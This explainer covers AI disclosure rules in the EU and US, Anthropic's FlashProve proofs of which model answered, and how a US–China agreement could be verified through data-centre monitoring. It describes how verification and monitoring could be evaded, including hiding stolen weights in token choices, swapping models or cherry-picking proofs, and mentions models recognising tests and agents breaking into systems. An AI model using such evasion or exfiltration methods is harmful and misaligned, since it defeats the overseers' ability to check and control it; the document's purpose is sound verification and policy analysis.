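
### Full reports for the regulator in Europe

The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential reporting than on publication. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how they trained the model and how much compute they used, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

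The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office their safety framework. By the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market, they must also send a report on its dangers and safeguards. They may not redact either document, except where national security law requires redactions to the model report. Companies publish summaries of both only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

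Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential and to request only the information they strictly need. The confidentiality requirement has an exception for cases set out in EU trade-secrets law, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

The AI Office can compare a published summary with the full report and judge whether the company had good reason to leave something out. It can request more documents, and the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the act, but the AI Office may have to ask them for information that signatories send automatically.

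Europeans can't see the reports, so they have to trust the AI Office to read them carefully and act on them. The office also becomes a target for thieves, and it is a foreign authority to American companies. The White House tried in September to keep unreleased American models from Britain. If it treated a company's biological test results as a national security matter, it might use the code's exception to keep them from the AI Office too.

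### An audit without publication

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Most of its text is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
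2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

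The signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but they don't promise to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the government. The accord leaves open whether auditors may publish anything. It needs no redaction clause because it requires no public document. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The third layer has this weakness because an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" could approve a weak control that works as the company designed it.

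Still, the accord, a national pledge, includes the outside audit that both states removed from their laws, though it does not promise the publication that those laws require. A future law could require both, and let the auditor read the unredacted documents and publish an opinion on whether each redaction was necessary. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time.

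### What was in force in December 2026

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who can compare the redacted and full versions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The company; a court or the Attorney General in a lawsuit; a whistleblower who has seen both |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, unless the new office obtains access through its rules |
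| EU AI Act and code | Duties since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Does not apply, since nothing has to be public |

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal any state law, and Cooley explained in March that the California and New York laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted.

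Members of Congress have drafted bills that would pre-empt, or override, state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. A Senate draft in September, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published in early December, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, although the new Congress might set a federal standard. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring disclosure itself, Americans would have only what companies chose to publish.

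### A finding about a pathogen

The rules differ most clearly when a company discovers something alarming. In a hypothetical case, a large American developer tests whether a new model can help people without biology training grow a dangerous virus. They complete 60% of the necessary steps with the model's help, compared with 20% using only the internet. The company spends four months building safeguards, then releases the model in the United States and Europe.

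| Rule | The public learns | The regulator learns | A rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, before release | Nothing | Perhaps a line in a confidential summary | Nothing |
| SB 53, at release | That the company assessed the risk, and a summary of the result | The same as the public | The same as the public |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53, or more if the office writes new rules | As under SB 53 |
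| EU code, before release | Nothing | That the model exists, if it passes the compute threshold | Nothing |
| EU code, at release | A short summary, if the company considers one necessary | Both percentages, the test design and the safeguards | The same as the public |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company tells others at the signatories' regular meetings |

Under SB 53 the finding would not count as a critical safety incident. The law reserves that term for cases such as a death or injury from stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of such harm. The company would not have to report the finding within 15 days, or at all. It might mention it in its quarterly summary, but only if it saw a risk from internal use, such as an employee misusing the model. California could therefore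 learn nothing during the four months when it could have been preparing hospitals or asking DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully. The European rules are not much better at this stage, because the full report is due only when the model goes on the market.

Rivals gain little from any of these rules. At release, they learn that a model can give this kind of help, but not how to reproduce the ability. The test tasks and the model's answers could help someone grow the virus, so the company has a strong public-safety reason to redact them.

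The company has a much weaker reason to remove the two percentages than to remove the tasks. The percentages contain no instructions, although an attacker might use them to decide which company's safeguards are worth breaking. But customers and voters could learn from them how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed, which the company might prefer to keep quiet. It could give the same justification for both removals. An official in Brussels with the full report could notice that the company had removed more than it needed to, but in California it would probably take a whistleblower or a lawsuit to find out.

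## Proving which model gave an answer without revealing it

An official who has read a company's unredacted test report still can't tell whether customers are using the model it describes. The company could give evaluators one version and customers another, perhaps a cheaper one or one it has trained further since the tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that customers can't tell which model answered them, and evaluators can't confirm that the company serves the model they tested. Reading the answers rarely helps, because a weaker model can often answer an ordinary question just as well.

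A company can also change how a model behaves without replacing it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a model trained to be impartial that favours one government or company whenever a classifier (a program that sorts questions) detects a certain subject. Such a change would be easier to hide than a change in training, because the company could apply it to very few users and quickly undo it. An evaluator outside that group would not see it.

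*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, which seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers could also use such proofs to detect tampering by an intruder or an employee. Anthropic had promised to build a prototype, and on 2 November 2026 it published one called FlashProve, developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

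### A fingerprint that fixes the weights

FlashProve begins with a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that the developer publishes. Nobody can feasibly find other weights with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't later pass off a different model as the original. Nor can anyone work out the weights from the fingerprint.

A plain fingerprint would still let outsiders test a guess. If they suspected a company of passing off a downloadable model as its own, they could compute that model's fingerprint and compare it with the company's. To prevent this, a commitment scheme that has to hide its contents completely mixes in random numbers that only the developer knows.

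The commitment connects an evaluator's tests to a customer's answers. Suppose METR tests a model, checks proofs that the answers came from weights with a certain fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint with its results. A customer who later receives a valid proof for the same fingerprint knows that the answer came from the weights METR tested. Neither METR nor the customer has to see the weights.

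### From answer to proof

Once the developer has published the commitment, it proves an answer in stages, which the Chinese technology journalist 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, describes from the technical report:

1. The model answers the customer straight away, without waiting for a proof.
2. Separate hardware later repeats the calculation from the saved prompt and answer, and records each step, including the multiplications and the rounding.
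3. The hardware turns this record into a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights, used according to the agreed rules, give that answer to that prompt.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

This is practical only because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, but checking a claimed result takes about three million. The checker picks a random column of 1,000 numbers and multiplies the claimed result by it. The checker then multiplies the second table by the same column, and the first table by the column this produces. The two final columns match if the claimed result is right and almost certainly differ if it is wrong.

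This shortcut requires the tables, and in FlashProve the tables are the secret weights. FlashProve instead uses an interactive oracle proof, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The developer encodes its record of the calculation so that any error spreads through much of it, commits to the encoded record, and then opens a few randomly chosen entries. A hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, determines those entries from the commitment. The developer can't tailor the record to the entries it will have to open, because any change to the record changes which entries are chosen. Anthropic aimed for 128-bit security, which means that forging a proof should take about 2¹²⁸ steps of work, far more than any computer could do.

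### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights that anyone can download. Each of the model's specialised layers contains 128 parts called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router picks one expert to run alongside another that all tokens share. So only about 17 billion weights are active for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only their computation. It also proves that the router picked the right expert, since otherwise a developer could use the wrong one without being detected.

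An Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second when it handled 24 requests together. Each batch took 223 seconds, so one chip could prove about 9,300 requests a day. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text, and the customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model and another 17.7 hours to check the proof. VerInf ran on different hardware and proved a somewhat different task, so the comparison is only approximate.

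FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the prompt. This is too short for a long document and far too short for most work by AI agents. The limit may rise soon, because a company called Attestable announced a system in August that handles up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable describes its measurements as early results.

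In the main test, each proof covered only the first token after the prompt and confirmed that the model scored it highest. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time. But the figure of 110 tokens a second includes prompt tokens, and the rate for reply tokens alone was about 39. Commercial services usually pick at random among several likely tokens instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A proof of such an answer would also have to cover the random choice, or the operator could pick whichever likely token they preferred.

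The test used a compressed version of Maverick that calculates in whole numbers. A service that rounds differently might give a different answer from the one in the proof, and 孙 lists differences in calculation among FlashProve's limitations.

FlashProve's checker needs the text that the model worked from, which for a reasoning model includes the reasoning trace as well as the prompt. A company that hides its traces from customers would have to show them or extend the proof to keep them secret too. The same applies to any hidden instructions that the company adds to a customer's question.

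The software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, that a dishonest one can't get a false claim accepted, and that the proof reveals nothing beyond the claim. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The team also wrote a second checking program in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The program that makes the proofs was not checked this way, and a mistake in it could leak the developer's weights.

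### The cost, and when to choose the answers

Anthropic compared FlashProve with ordinary software running Maverick on eight H100s. Making the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time, or about 94 times when the ordinary software ran at its highest tested load. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, gives the range as 70 to 95.

A company that uses 1,000 chips to answer customers would therefore need another 70,000 to 95,000 to prove every answer. Proving one answer in a thousand would take 70 to 95 extra chips, an increase of 7% to 9.5%. The percentage increase might be smaller for a service that writes long answers, because Anthropic's comparison covers the stage in which a model reads its prompt, and writing takes more chip time per token than reading.

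Sampling works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which answers the checker will pick. Otherwise the developer could use the tested model for those answers and a cheaper one for the rest, and every proof would be valid. The developer must therefore fix its answers before anyone chooses among them, just as the host in the warhead protocol finishes the preloads before the inspector picks. It publishes the commitment to the weights, answers its customers, and commits to a log of everything it sent. The checker then draws answers at random and asks for proofs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes the same order for monitoring whole data centres. The developer would keep the evidence and hand over only signed fingerprints of it, and the checker could later demand to examine a random part of the evidence.

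A developer that can't prove a chosen answer must be treated as failing the check. Otherwise, it could avoid any awkward case by claiming to have lost a file.

FlashProve hides the model but not the conversation from the person checking the answer, so an evaluator who sampled strangers' conversations would have to read them. If the evaluator checked only its own questions, the developer might recognise the account and make sure the right model answered. Customers are in a better position because they already have their own conversations and can ask for a proof of any of them without warning. If even a few did so, a developer that often switched models would run a serious risk of being caught.

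Proving answers after they are sent saves the customer from waiting, but it means problems are found later. If an intruder tampers with an answer, the customer may act on it before the proof fails. The company also cannot take back any secrets that an answer has already leaked.

### Cheaper checks that need more trust

| Method | Extra computing | Who handles the weights | Whom an outsider must trust |
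|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve on one answer in 1,000 | 7–9.5% | The developer | No particular party, if the mathematics and the checking program are sound |
| Confidential computing | Little | The developer, in a sealed part of a chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and anyone who can physically reach it |
| Re-running one answer in 1,000 | About 0.1% | The developer, or a checker with a copy | Whoever re-runs the answers |

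Confidential computing uses chips that encrypt a program and its data whenever they leave a sealed part of the hardware, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with this key, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The program can then compute the fingerprint of the weights it loads, so a customer can find out which model answered with much less computation than FlashProve requires. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute already uses signed statements of this kind.

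The same hardware could protect an evaluator's secrets as well as a developer's. Developers could train on leaked test questions, which would make the test useless, and some questions about biological weapons are themselves dangerous. In a private evaluation, the developer loads its weights into the sealed part and the evaluator loads its questions. A program runs the test and acts as an information barrier by releasing only the score. Before handing anything over, each side reads the program's code and checks the signed fingerprint to confirm that the chip is running exactly that code. Private evaluation suits fixed questions better than open-ended investigations such as METR's study of GPT-5.

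Both sides have to trust the chip. If the manufacturer has made a mistake or kept a copy of the key, the signature proves very little. The developer under suspicion may also own the machine, and so be able to physically tamper with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers untrusted suppliers a severe problem for any treaty that depends on features built into chips, and warns that states may have to replace insecure chips. China, for example, would have to accept signatures from American-designed chips. If engineers solved these problems, confidential computing could still leave less room for error than any other method in that paper.

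A checker can verify an answer without a special chip by running the same weights on the original prompt and comparing the results. A computer makes a model's random choices from a starting number called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can repeat them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that outputs can still vary, even when the model always takes the highest-scoring token, mainly because a server handles varying numbers of requests together, which changes how it rounds numbers. A checker therefore has to tolerate a few mismatches, and a dishonest developer could use that tolerance to hide small changes.

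If the developer re-runs the model to check an answer, outsiders still have to take its word for the result. Anyone else who re-runs it needs the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes solving this by re-running a random sample on computers cut off from every network. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they mature.

### Catching weights on their way out

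Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose that developers re-run answers to defend their own weights against theft, a use that doesn't require convincing outsiders. Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its systems, because weights are much larger than ordinary text. But servers that answer customers send out about a terabyte of tokens a day, and a company can't block that traffic without shutting down its service. An intruder who controlled one of these servers could hide pieces of the weights in the answers.

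If a model considers 16 words about equally likely to come next, an intruder can send four bits of hidden information by choosing one of them, and the text will still read normally. But a checker who knows the seed also knows which word the model should have picked. Unless rounding differences explain it, any other word is suspicious, and a long run of wrong words is very unlikely to be an accident.

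The compressed Maverick weights take up about 232 gigabytes. If an intruder could use 1% of a terabyte a day for hidden messages, sending the weights out would take about 23 days. If checking cut the usable share to 0.01%, it would take more than six years. Both percentages are invented, but checks that miss some messages can still be worth having because they slow the theft. The company has to keep the checking computer separate from the one it checks, or an intruder could take over both and approve the stolen data.

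### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve can show that certain weights produced an answer, even one that explains how to grow a virus, but it can't show that the weights are safe. Customers still depend on evaluators' tests for evidence of safety, and those tests can mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-5 sometimes did.

Much of a company's protection also lies outside the weights. For example, proving that the right Claude model wrote each reply would not have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters. If the filters are also models, the company could commit to them too and prove that they examined the conversation, but this would take more computation.

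Proofs would reveal some of the hidden changes that Forethought worries about. If a company altered the calculation for certain users, or sent their questions to a different model, it could not produce valid proofs for those answers. If it secretly added instructions to a prompt, the proof would not match the customer's copy of the prompt. But a company could still follow the rules for the answers it might have to prove and run any other model elsewhere.

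Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator could require a company to prove that its chips had spent a certain period answering questions. The proofs would show that this work took place, but as 孙 notes, they would not rule out that the company was training other models at the same time. That makes FlashProve less useful for slowing down AI development.

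Anthropic also suggests proving that a search found nothing. A developer could show that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in software without finding any. At FlashProve's rate for reply tokens, the proof would take one chip about seven hours, if the model could work within the length limit. But the developer might have run the search ten times with differently worded prompts, found flaws in nine runs and proved only the tenth. A buyer of the software could prevent this by setting the prompts and the number of attempts beforehand.

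FlashProve does not hide a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and experts. This was not a problem for Maverick, because Meta had published the architecture along with the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret, and METR classes architectures among the most sensitive information it holds. To give customers proofs for Claude, Anthropic could publish its architecture, but rivals could learn from it. It could instead build a more general proof that hides the architecture too, which would probably take more computation. Or it could give the architecture only to METR, which would check the proofs and announce the result. Customers would then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about which model had answered.

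## Checking data centres under a US–China agreement

FlashProve can show that certain chips spent time answering questions, but a state that promised to slow down its AI development would have to show what all of its chips were doing. Anthropic helped put such a promise on the agenda in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly and that the United States should try to bring China along.

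### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet.

Amodei's essay proposes three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but he is much more cautious about the third step, saying governments should coordinate "to the extent this is possible" while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

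Embedded evaluators don't solve that problem. Beijing would be unlikely to accept METR's assessment of Anthropic, and METR has had to assess DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) restates the last step as working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". It calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its next models.

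### What the critics answered

Chinese officials and commentators saw the plan as an attempt to contain China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called it proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while he tried to widen the American lead.

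Whatever Amodei's motives, this is an obstacle to a deal. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal that slows AI development in both countries.

Other critics wanted more from Amodei. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland thinks the slowdown may need to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which probably makes an international agreement unavoidable. Lifland also thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to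 show China that it is serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions alone.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects the AI industry to capture its evaluators if the government doesn't force companies to admit them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. The problem is worse between states, because no higher government can make the United States or China admit an inspector.

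### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark but argues that talks need only a shared fear of losing control of AI, not mutual trust. It also describes a post by China's state broadcaster that many observers read as setting out Beijing's two conditions for talks. The first is that any rules separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second is that the United States first show that the rules bind its own companies, including through third-party audits. The think tank considers the second condition mostly met, citing evidence that includes an Illinois law that will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028.

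Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence".

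Bessent added on 10 November that the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

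These agreements rely on each government's word. A state can choose not to report an incident, or describe a serious one as minor. The promise about military decisions would be particularly hard to check, because an inspector would need to know how an army's software and chain of command work in a crisis.

Daley describes a more demanding agreement that would still let both countries keep developing AI. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute, and would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs. A jointly run technical office would compare records from the data centres with lists of chips, and could ask for access if they didn't match. Each side would have warning of the other's advances, so neither would have to prepare for a sudden leap. But if a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would lose by giving warning, and Daley concedes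 that it would have no reason to sign.

Inspectors could check a limit on computation more easily than Amodei's waiting period. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set this limit in total operations or in operations per second, both of which relate to physical equipment. To check a waiting period, inspectors would have to find out which model a company's researchers were using that week and judge whether it was much more capable than the last one.

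### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, sets out how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The inspecting state needs to know that the other side trained its declared models as it said, and that those models meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test. It also needs to know that the declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work and that there are no secret data centres.

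Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check compliance, which they call layers. The layers are largely independent, so a party that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | How it could fail | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs ran, from signed logs | Code, data and weights, if a sealed computer reads the logs | The chip's maker leaves a secret weakness | Basic versions are common; treaty-grade versions need research |
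| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The content of the traffic, if the analysis is sealed | The owner sends data by another route, or the tap spies | Designs |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | What the chips calculated | Errors leave room for secret work | Sensors and analysis need development |
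| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Anything outside the narrow subject of the programme | Staff are loyal, afraid or few | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between their accounts | Technical details, if the rules limit the questions | Staff lie well | Could start soon |
| Spying | Whatever agents, satellites and intercepts find | Whatever the other state can protect | The spies miss something or can't reveal their evidence | Needs no agreement |

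Chips with security features like those used for confidential computing could log their own work. Of the six methods, this would give the most complete view, but it would depend most on the chip's maker.

Developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results because no single chip can do the work. A tap on the cables between the chips can record that exchange, and a computer can later check whether the declared program would have produced it. Owners could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents one such device, which was a schematic design as of June 2026.

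Power meters reveal much less about what the chips are computing, so a state may accept them more readily, but they can miss secret work. If analysts can predict a data centre's power use to within 5%, the owner of a million declared chips could hide the work of 50,000 inside that margin. The owner would have to spread the secret work over many buildings, which makes training slower and harder, but inspectors could not rule it out from the meters alone.

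The chance that a whistleblower reports a violation depends mostly on how many people have to know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten people it falls to 18%. A government would pick those people for their loyalty and could threaten their families, so the real chance in either country might be far lower. The chance will also fall as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer staff will know what a project is doing.

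Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. But they expect cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore have had to rely at first on staff and spies, which work best against large conspiracies.

### One declared run from start to finish

The technical layers are easier to understand in a single case. Suppose the agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and a company plans to train a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days. That comes to slightly more than 10²⁶ if each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A check could go as follows:

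1. The company declares the site, the chips and the planned compute to the joint office. It also hands over cryptographic fingerprints of its training program and data, and keeps the originals.
2. Taps record the traffic between the chips and sign a fingerprint of each recording. Every 14 minutes or so the company saves a copy of the half-trained weights and sends the office that copy's fingerprint. This divides the run into 10,000 segments.
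3. Each week the two states draw segments at random. Each state picks a secret number and sends the other its fingerprint, and then both reveal their numbers and add them. Neither can steer the total, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's.
4. The company brings the data, program and saved weights for the chosen segments to a sealed building that both states trust. Computers there repeat the 14 minutes of training. They check that it ends in the weights the company saved and that the calculation explains the recorded traffic, and they search the program and data for anything the agreement forbids.
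5. The building's computers release only a yes or a no, and then erase everything.

If a fraction *f* of the segments break the rules and the office checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are in breach, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of segments hardly matters, so a longer run with the same share in breach doesn't need more checks. If only 0.1% are in breach, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

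A sealed building with 1,000 chips would need about 90 days to repeat 300 of this run's 10,000 segments, or 3%. If the company saved its weights ten times as often, each segment would be a tenth as long, and repeating 300 of them would take about nine days. But if each saved copy takes five terabytes, the copies would then fill 500 petabytes instead of 50.

Rechecking a sample of segments will probably catch a company that cheats throughout the training run, but it will probably miss one that needs to cheat in only a few. A developer can teach a nearly finished model a new skill with much less than 1% of the original compute. The office would therefore do better to recheck the last few segments every time and to test the finished model inside the sealed building.

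Chip errors can also make an honest company fail checks. If they caused one honest segment in a thousand to mismatch, the company would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Allowing one mismatch would cut the false alarm rate to about 4%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a company that cheats on 1% of segments from 95% to 80%. Getting back to 95% would take about 475 checks. Both governments would have to settle these numbers before the first run, because afterwards each would know which choice suited it.

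Daley notes that finding a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. The office should therefore check every week. Checking 21 segments a week gives it about a 19% chance each week of catching a company that cheats on 1% of segments, and a better than even chance of catching it within the first four weeks.

The rival state learns that a training run exists, where it is, how large it is and whether it passed. A series of declarations also shows how often a company starts large projects and how quickly they grow, and the racing models suggest that this information is dangerous when two rivals are close. The sealed building adds a risk of theft. A copy saved in the last week of training is nearly the finished model, so a thief who got that one file out would have almost everything the company was protecting.

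Daley wants the inspected side to be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust inspectors to ignore what they see. Daley calls this property filterability and says it is still conjecture whether monitoring of large data centres could achieve it against a hostile state. The yes-or-no result is a good start because it is so short, but its timing and the traffic recordings waiting to be checked are harder to control.

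### Cruder checks and sealed boxes

The 2025 catalogue of mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the source of the proposal for a rerun in a trusted data centre, also includes low-tech measures. Inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips. States could build AI data centres away from military sites so that inspections would not reveal military secrets.

Separation raises Coe and Vaynman's upper limit on monitoring and requires no new device. However, it takes years if the data centres already exist, and it does little to protect commercial secrets.

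Counting chips is simple and exposes few secrets, but it doesn't show how the chips are used. An inspector who finds all 30,000 chips a company declared has learned that nobody moved them, but not whether they are training a forbidden model.

One compromise is a tamper-resistant enclosure, a sealed box around a server with sensors that detect any attempt to open or drill it and then erase the secret key the box uses to sign its reports. The owner can still use the chips inside but can't disconnect the monitoring device without leaving a trace. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites Happel's 2026 work on enclosures for AI chips, and Baker and colleagues say that suitable enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured.

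Repairs could be the main difficulty. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a data centre with 30,000 would have to replace about four a day, and each replacement would mean breaking the seal on a box. Inspectors would have to live on the site or let the owner's staff break and renew the seals. In an exercise that lasted only days, the British and Norwegian teams had trouble keeping seals on a painted wall.

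In an Oxford report on AI verification, Harack and colleagues (2025) accept the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe and look for checks that would establish compliance while revealing nothing else. Like Baker and colleagues, they discuss network-level monitoring. The sealed rerun comes closest to revealing only compliance. MIRI's low-tech checks reveal more, because a human inspector inevitably sees other things, but states know how to carry them out. In late 2026 a sensible first agreement would have combined counting, separation and interviews, with the sealed rerun to follow once both sides had tested it.

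### Chips that nobody declared

The devices only monitor data centres where they are installed, so they cannot detect a hidden one. At the start, a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would need the same 30,000 chips for 100 days, which would require a large building with a heavy power supply. But if training methods keep improving at the pace Kembery cites, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with about 4,300 chips. That site would draw roughly six megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories, so it would be hard to identify by satellite.

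Chip counts would have to be very accurate to rule out a secret data centre. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99.5% of them, the missing 5,000 are enough to fill one. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with missing material, but they have had decades to build up records. For AI chips, the best place to start a register is the factory, since chips already sold may have had several owners.

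One possible tool comes from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers whose positions are known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, there and back, must be within 200 kilometres of it. A chip moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate, because a nearby chip can also reply late.

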